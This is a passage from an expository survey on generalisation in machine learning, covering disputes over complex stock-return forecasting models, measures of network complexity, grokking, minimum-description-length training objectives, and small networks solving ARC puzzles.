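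Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, argue that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. Yang Jaewon (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, summarises their replies to Nagel. When Kelly and Malamud used false predictors with the same persistence and correlations as the real ones but no connection to returns, the forecasts lost their power. They also say that a model naturally fails if someone changes the returns but not the predictors, because this breaks the relation it was meant to find. They see Nagel's simple rule as a distillation, a small copy of what the large model found.

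The two experiments with altered predictors could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Nagel kept the dates of the volatile periods. If Kelly and Malamud's false predictors were volatile at other times, a strategy that depends on this timing would have failed with them. Kelly and Malamud's reply about changed returns is weaker. A model that learned from its 12 months of data should have picked up the reversals or found nothing, but the model kept betting in the wrong direction.

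Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Jonathan Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random weights, so no investor could have earned them. When Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts over the draws before measuring performance and added a constant term to the regression, simple models did best. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is in effect a large one, and that the constant term reintroduces momentum. They add that the simple models do much worse on other measures of investment performance.

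Álvaro Cartea and colleagues showed that errors in measuring the predictors can cancel the benefit of complexity. Kelly and Malamud reply that enough noise ruins any model. Hasan Fallahgoul calculated that samples of this size don't contain enough information to learn a complex relation. A real pattern can go undetected in a small sample, so *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses models with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a minimum for how predictable returns really are.

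For windows of 12 months, Nagel has the better case. The model has 12,000 weights, but it behaves much like a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and that rule relies on recent data, as the flu heuristic does. This doesn't show that large models fail with more data. Nagel says that, given decades of history, the same method could look for distant months that resembled the present and learn from what happened next. He also thinks a shorter history might be enough if the model learned from many stocks at once.

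### Large models in a changing market

A longer history brings back the problem of old data. Laguerre compares random-feature models with a forecast of zero and derives how strong the predictable signal must be for the models to do better. If the penalty on the weights is too small, the models do worse however strong the signal is. If the relation between predictors and returns changes after training, the signal has to be stronger. If the signal is weaker in the new data than in the old, adding features increases the damage.

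In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) choose the model and the training period together, rather than choosing the model first. They split the error into three parts, which come from what the model can't represent, from estimating it on limited data, and from using outdated data. A more complex model reduces the first part but increases the second. A longer history reduces the second but may increase the third. Their method compares candidate models two at a time and chooses how much recent data to use for each comparison.

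They tested it on 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. Its R², measured against a forecast of zero, was 0.049, 14% higher than the best fixed window's. In the 1990 recession, its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window, and the medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero. But in 2001 the best long window had an R² of 0.117, close to the method's 0.125, and in 2008 it had 0.039 to the method's 0.041. Old data can therefore still be useful in a crisis, and a forecaster who switched to using only recent data at every sign of trouble would sometimes lose accuracy.

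Forecasts can also change the patterns they rely on. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found in 2016 that the returns to stock-market predictors were 58% lower after academics published them. *Algometrics* (2026) adds that complex models trained on similar data may trade in the same direction, even if nobody intends it, and so weaken the pattern they all rely on. A test on historical data can't detect this, because nobody was trading on the model at the time.

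Some changes are regular enough for a model to learn. In 2024 Kai Helli and colleagues trained a version of TabPFN on artificial tables whose causal relations shifted over time. On 18 data sets, some real and some artificial, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best of the other methods. Because its training covered many kinds of gradual change, it could use old rows without treating them as current. That training doesn't prepare it for kinds of change its developers didn't anticipate. Gigerenzer recommends heuristics for those situations.

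## Whether forcing a network to be compact makes it generalise

Networks that predict well can often be compressed into short descriptions. Having a short description may cause a network to predict well, or both may result from something else, such as the regularity of the data. If shortness is the cause, training a network to have a shorter description should improve its predictions on new cases.

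### Which measures track test error

Researchers first looked for correlations between complexity and generalisation. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks to recognise small images. For CIFAR-10 they tried three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, giving 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because differences in that loss would themselves have predicted test error. They then checked how 40 measures of complexity correlated with the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error.

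Their score, Kendall's τ, is the share of all network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and an uninformative one 0. A negative score means networks with higher complexity tended to have smaller gaps.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 |
| Spectral bound (how far the layers can stretch an input) | −0.54 | −0.91 |
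| Path norm (weights multiplied along every route through the network) | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness (how easily small changes to the weights raise training error) | 0.48 | 0.82 |

Sharpness did best, which mildly supports Wilson's view, because sharpness is the opposite of the flatness he links to short descriptions. But even sharpness ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Some of the correlation may also come from the settings, because a change in depth can affect both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on depth, with networks of equal depth ranked at random, would score 0.36, almost as much as the path norm.

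*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judged measures of generalisation by their worst results, because averages can hide failures. It tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments that differed in network width, depth, learning rate or the amount of training data. Every measure got the effect of at least one kind of change wrong every time. Most worked adequately when the amount of data changed, but none was reliable when width or depth changed.

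Dziugaite and colleagues also show how a measure can appear in a valid bound without being a cause of generalisation. A linear classifier assigns a case to a class by the sign of a weighted sum. Doubling all the weights therefore makes them larger without changing any classification or the test error.

Small changes in training can have a similar effect on measures for deep networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on small pictures of clothing. With one common training method, the path norm, one such measure, was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With another method, it was around 0.1 and showed no steady trend. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raised it to 100,000 or more. The test error hardly changed.

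One measure in their tests did track the difficulty of the data, namely the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. Mingard and colleagues estimated a closely related quantity. This result supports the idea that a network's design favours simple rules. However, the measure doesn't depend on how the network is trained, so it can't explain why one way of training generalises better than another.

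Yang and colleagues found the highest recent correlations, using 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They took the length of the prequential code, in which the network predicts each block of labels before training on it, and subtracted the finished network's loss on the same labels. On CIFAR-10, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.25 for the best-known measure of the information stored in the weights.

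They also prove that, under certain conditions, this difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. But the high correlation comes partly from how the difference is calculated. The prequential code adds up the network's losses on labels it has not yet trained on, so subtracting the training loss gives something close to a generalisation gap, averaged over the growth of the training set. The difference is a good predictor, but the correlation doesn't show that short descriptions cause good predictions.

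### Grokking

A single network sometimes moves from memorising to generalising during training, so researchers can track how its complexity changes. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks could fit their training examples perfectly but fail on new examples for a long time before suddenly getting them right. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition in which numbers wrap round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 20% of the 12,769 possible additions. Listing the answers in that data takes about 17,400 bits, whereas a program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary takes far fewer.

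To estimate a network's complexity, they simplified its weights as much as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They rounded the weights, replaced each layer's table of weights with a sum of a few simple patterns, and ran an ordinary file-compression program on the result. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by compressing the weights directly, because most of the information in raw weights is noise left over from their random starting values and from training.

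The networks' complexity rose while they memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without any penalty stayed complex and never generalised. Detecting the rise and fall requires a good estimate of complexity, since the size of the directly compressed weights barely changed.

DeMoss and colleagues also tried to make the networks simpler. They point out that small weights need not have short descriptions. A weight between 0 and λ, stored in steps of δ, takes

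log₂(λ/δ) bits

Weight decay, the usual penalty, pulls weights towards zero and so lowers λ, but a small weight can still carry information in its later digits. They therefore added random noise to the weights during training. The noise makes fine digits useless, which raises δ. They also penalised the number of patterns needed to reproduce each layer, using the formula

H = −Σ s ln s

where each s is one pattern's share of the total strength. Four equally strong patterns give an effective number, e^H, of 4, and a single dominant pattern gives about 1.

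With these additions, the networks generalised and were the most compressible. But networks with weight decay alone also grokked, although they stayed more complex. The new penalties were always combined with weight decay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shorter description from that of smaller weights. It shows only that some form of regularisation helped on these tasks. Even the simplest networks were too complex for the Occam bound to give a useful guarantee.

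*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that generalisation comes so late because complex solutions with low training error may be easier to reach from the usual starting weights than simple ones. Training would then find a complex solution first and a simple one only later. The paper also notes that networks can grok without an explicit penalty, so DeMoss and colleagues' networks don't represent all unpenalised networks.

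### Starting from a perfect network

One way to test an objective, the quantity that training minimises, is to start with a network that already has the right answer and see whether training keeps it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using six formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. One contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, so a network has to count the a's to predict the next letter correctly. For each language, they started with a small "golden" network whose probabilities matched the true ones.

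Their objective is the two-part sum from the weather example, which they write as

|H| + |D:H|

|H| covers the network's units, connections and weights, and |D:H| covers the training strings. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code, whereas 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, has a long one despite being smaller.

Gradient descent can't minimise this sum, because the length of a fraction changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. In one experiment, every network started as a copy of the golden network and only its weights could change. The table shows how much the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible loss.

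| Language | MDL | Absolute weights (lasso) | Squared weights (ridge) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Fragment of English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

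On the two counting languages, the choice of penalty made almost no difference. On the last three, the networks trained without MDL gave some correct symbols a probability of zero. Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with a tiny probability; otherwise, the networks' losses would have been infinite.

MDL simplified the networks too much when the search could also remove units and connections. For the language with two kinds of bracket, the search replaced the 579-bit golden network with a 327-bit one. The new network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so the total fell from about 2,701 bits to 2,457, but its loss on test strings was 2% above the minimum. For the fragment of English, the search cut the network from 870 bits to 414, and the shorter network gave some correct symbols a probability of zero. With about 500 training strings, a rule slightly simpler than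 the true one scored better on the objective.

Abudy and colleagues also trained golden networks for three of the languages by gradient descent, with each of the two usual penalties and with none. All drifted away from the perfect solution, mostly by less than 1%. The losses were largest for one kind of bracket, where the networks ended 4% to 5% above the minimum with a penalty and 1% above it without one. Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength for each penalty in this test, whereas people normally choose it by cross-validation, so a milder penalty might have done less harm.

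These experiments mainly show that an MDL objective can preserve a good solution rather than find one. In 2022 Nur Lan and colleagues used MDL with a genetic search to find perfect networks for several formal languages, but the search failed on strings with two kinds of bracket.

### A good solution that training can't find

Gradient descent is much faster than genetic search, so a practical method needs a description length that changes smoothly with the weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed one for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their method gives each weight a range of possible values instead of a single number. The objective is

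KL(β‖α) + average of log₂(1/P(labels | weights))

where β describes the spread of values for the weights after training and α is the prior. KL is the same formula as in requential coding. If a weight's value doesn't matter, it can keep the whole spread of the prior and take no bits. If it has to be one of two equally common values, it takes one bit.

The prior is a mixture of several bell curves shared by groups of weights, and it is adjusted during training. Weights that cluster around a few values therefore have short descriptions. Shaw and colleagues prove that, as transformers grow, an objective of this kind can have a minimum as low as that of any two-part code, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The proof uses the fact that a large enough transformer can simulate any computer program. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum.

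Urdshals and colleagues explain that neural networks need new theory about minimum description length (MDL). The standard results assume that every setting of the weights gives a different model, but in a neural network different settings can give the same one.

Shaw and colleagues tested their objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. They trained 42-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. For comparison, they wrote a program that reads the digits one at a time and flips its answer at every 1, and translated it into transformer weights.

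| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

By this objective, the hand-built network is more than 3,000 times shorter than the one trained from a random start, and it is the only one that handles longer strings. A plain list of the 100,000 labels would take about 100,000 bits, so the network trained from a random start is 28 times longer than the list. Because that network isn't short, its failure on longer strings is little evidence about how well short networks generalise.

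A different training method, stochastic gradient descent, also failed. The resulting network's weights took up 2.4 million bits, and it fitted the training labels badly and scored 49.6% on longer strings.

To find out why, Shaw and colleagues gave a tiny network the task of copying four binary digits. With hand-set weights, the total description took 99 bits. The best total from random starting weights was 337 bits. When they counted the bits for the weights in full in the objective, the network's description shrank to about 3 bits and it got only 54% of the answers right. During training, the mixture of bell curves had merged into a single hump, so clustering the weights around a few values no longer shortened the description. Shaw and colleagues suspect this is part of the problem.

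Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods of compressing networks have not led to an MDL penalty that reliably improves generalisation. Similarly, in the genomic bottleneck experiments, compression usually lowered accuracy on the original task and helped with only some new tasks.

### Small networks on the ARC puzzles

Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, known as ARC, test generalisation from very little data. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few before-and-after pairs of grids and must apply the same change to a new grid.

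*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, an initially untrained network with 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it trains on that puzzle alone, with the answer removed, by minimising the number of bits needed to describe the puzzle. If every output grid is the mirror image of its input, "mirror the input" takes far fewer bits than listing each output cell by cell. A network that has found this shorter description can apply it to the new grid to produce the answer.

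CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. This is this section's best evidence that optimising for a short description can itself lead to generalisation, because the network had almost nothing else to learn from. The network's design must also contribute, since it determines which rules have short descriptions.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced, has 7 million weights in two layers and no MDL objective. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and applies the same small network f to both:

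notes ← f(notes, answer + puzzle), several times

answer ← f(answer, notes)

The cycle then repeats using the same network, which gives a long computation a short description. Shaw and colleagues also do this in their proof, where repeated layers share weights.

TRM solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. On both benchmarks, it scored higher than several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also beat its forerunner, the 27-million-weight Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

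TRM's lead over the larger network could have causes other than its small size. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) lists other changes, including a running average of the weights, which reduces overfitting, and a different way of calculating the training updates. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a version with more sets of notes scored 77.6% in one test, down from 87.4%. But extra notes mostly add working memory and hardly lengthen the network's description.

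TRM is also small only compared with language models. Its predecessor learned from about 1,000 examples per task. With that many examples, even at one bit per weight, the Occam bound would allow a gap of 49 between TRM's training error and its true error, though no error rate can exceed 1.

Larger or more elaborate systems do much better. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o3 had already far outscored both networks, using much more computation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the December 2026 results solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. All the winning entries can run without an internet connection, so they don't depend on the largest commercial models. Faisal credits the progress partly to adapting systems during the test, as CompressARC does.

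The latest large models have been tested differently, on ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to explore an interactive environment without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000. EconoTimes (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with a special adapter. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of CompressARC and TRM, which were tested on static puzzles.

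Small size therefore let the two networks learn with little computation and little data. It didn't produce the highest accuracy, and neither network can do as wide a range of tasks as a large language model.

### Why pressing for shortness can fail

When a compact network predicts badly, the objective may be wrong, training may have missed the objective's minimum, or the task may have no short solution. Researchers can often tell which by scoring a known good solution on the same objective.

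If a good solution scores worse than the trained network, the objective is at fault. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), Lan and colleagues built a perfect network for strings of a's followed by equally many b's. With a penalty on squared weights, where lower scores are better, it scored about 37,200 because some of its weights were very large. The best trained network scored 42 but predicted only 77% of the test symbols correctly. A more thorough search would not have helped, since the perfect network was far from the objective's minimum. With a minimum description length (MDL) objective, the perfect network scored better than the trained one, at about 3,900 versus 5,900.

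If the good solution scores better but training doesn't find it, the training method is at fault, as in Shaw and colleagues' parity test. The training method may also be why the shared learning rules in Palm and colleagues' walking robot failed even on familiar bodies.

A simplicity penalty can also fail to help because ordinary training already has the same effect. Jiang and colleagues warn that researchers can't simply switch off a training method's implicit biases. A penalty's failure to improve results is therefore weak evidence that simplicity doesn't matter.

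Showing that a task has no short solution is much harder, because no program can find the shortest description in general. People can state the rule of most ARC puzzles in a sentence or two, so CompressARC's failures on the other 80% probably come from its code or its training. For photographs, nobody has written a compact and accurate classifier by hand, so researchers have no known short solution to score. Shuvaev and colleagues' most compressed image network was much less accurate than an ordinary one. They may have missed a better short solution, or none may exist.
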